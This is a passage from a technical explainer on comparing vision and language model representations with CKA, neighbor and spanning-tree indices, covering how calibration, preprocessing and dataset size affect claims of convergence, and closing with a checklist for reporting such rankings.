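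*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself destroy a trend. CKA's chance score grows with effective dimension, so it differs from layer to layer. The threshold for the maximum follows the layer pair with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. The following numbers are made up to show the effect:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
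|---|---|---|
| CKA of the best layer pair | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance score of that pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance score of any pair | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Calibrated score if the researcher had fixed the best pair in advance | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The larger model is more similar at the layer that matters, but the calibrated maximum ranks it second because one of its other layers has a high effective dimension. The correction is still valid for testing whether any layers are related, but the size of the corrected score is not a fair measure of how similar they are.

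Real models behaved in this way. For each of four language model families, the paper correlated model size with CKA to the vision models:

| Family | Maximum over layers | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. It is therefore unclear whether overall geometry converges. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results cover only three model sizes each, so any given order would occur by chance one time in six.

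The two papers disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed its trend, but in the four families it changed the trend by at most 0.06. Theory supports the smaller change. After shuffling, debiased scores average zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that their standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,024 examples. Subtracting a threshold of about that size should barely affect a ranking unless the scores are close to zero.

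Preprocessing had a larger effect than calibration. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling each response to length one. With the cap, the trend at middle depth in BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbor score, after subtracting chance. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. The cap changed the neighbor score's trend even though differences in width don't affect that score.

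### Neighbors, distances and larger data sets

Gröger and colleagues also concluded that models agree about neighbors but not about the distances to them. They based this on CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (width 0.1), which was close to 1 before calibration and close to 0 afterward. The kernel's width alone may explain that result. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, a picture and its nearest neighbor in the same Wikipedia set had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in a DINOv2 model. For responses of length one, that gives a squared distance of 0.40 and a kernel value of exp(−0.40/0.02), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The Gram matrix is practically the identity, so CKA is near 1 for any two models and shuffling cannot lower it.

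*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions: whether an index looks at nearby or distant examples, and whether it records which examples are linked or how far apart they are. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. On the same 204 pairs, the share of links common to two models' trees still trended upward after calibration. The paper takes this as evidence of convergence beyond local neighborhoods.

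A spanning tree always links each example to its nearest neighbor. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared, so the tree score is mostly a neighbor score with k = 1. The tree's other links matched more often than chance, but with no established trend.

To account for distances, You and colleagues put both models' distances on a common scale and weighted each shared link by exp(−|log ratio of its two lengths|/τ). Smaller values of τ lowered the similarity and flattened the trend. A 1 percent difference in length gives a weight of 0.99 at τ = 1, 0.37 at τ = 0.01 and practically zero at τ = 0.0001, so the strictest setting requires nearly identical lengths. The flat trend at that setting shows that the models don't match to within a fraction of a percent, which few people would expect of independently trained networks.

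The number of examples also changes the result. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared a DINOv2 model with an OpenLLaMA model and searched for neighbors in increasingly large collections. With k = 10 neighbors, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 examples to 0.008 among 15 million. Among one million examples, more capable language models no longer scored higher, but the trend returned when k was raised to 1 percent of the collection. The paper concludes that pictures and captions share only coarse structure, and that the original k of 10 out of 1,024 was a coarse measure.

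Part of the fall follows from the index's definition, because the ten nearest neighbors lie closer in a denser collection and the index then depends on finer distinctions. But this can't explain all of it, since pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. *From Plato to Aristotle* found a similar difference on photographs from the COCO collection. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical vision–language score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score between two copies of a language model trained from different seeds barely changed.

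*Back into Plato's Cave* also tested whether the trend holds for newer models, evaluating 55 language models on the original 1,024 examples. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' neighbor scores worse than the newer models' average would have. On two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction, the line still had some predictive value, with an R² of 0.30 and 0.49. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are informative enough, including after calibration. The two results may be compatible, because short captions limit how much information a language model receives about a picture. Both papers report that vision and language models remain far less similar to each other than models of the same modality.

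### What to report with a ranking

A reader can judge a ranking only if the report includes the choices that could have reversed it:

- The number of examples, the width and effective dimension of every layer, and k for neighbor scores.
- All preprocessing, including centering, capping, scaling and the averaging of tokens or positions. If a common alternative changes the order, the report should say so.
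- How the researchers chose the layers. Results at layers fixed in advance belong next to any maximum, together with the number of layer pairs searched.
- The raw score, the average shuffled score and the corrected score for each model. If only the corrected scores produce the ranking, or only the raw ones do, the reader needs to know.
- The uncertainty of each difference. One way to estimate it is to recompute both models' scores on the same random halves of the examples and count how often their order changes. Drawing examples with replacement is a bad idea here, because duplicates are perfect neighbors in both networks and inflate the scores.
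- The number of independently trained models behind a trend, which is usually far smaller than the number of pairs.
- A realistic upper limit, such as the score of two good models of the same modality. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, vision–language similarity on ImageNet reached 83 to 92 percent of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by RSA.
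- A second index with different invariances, chosen before seeing the results.
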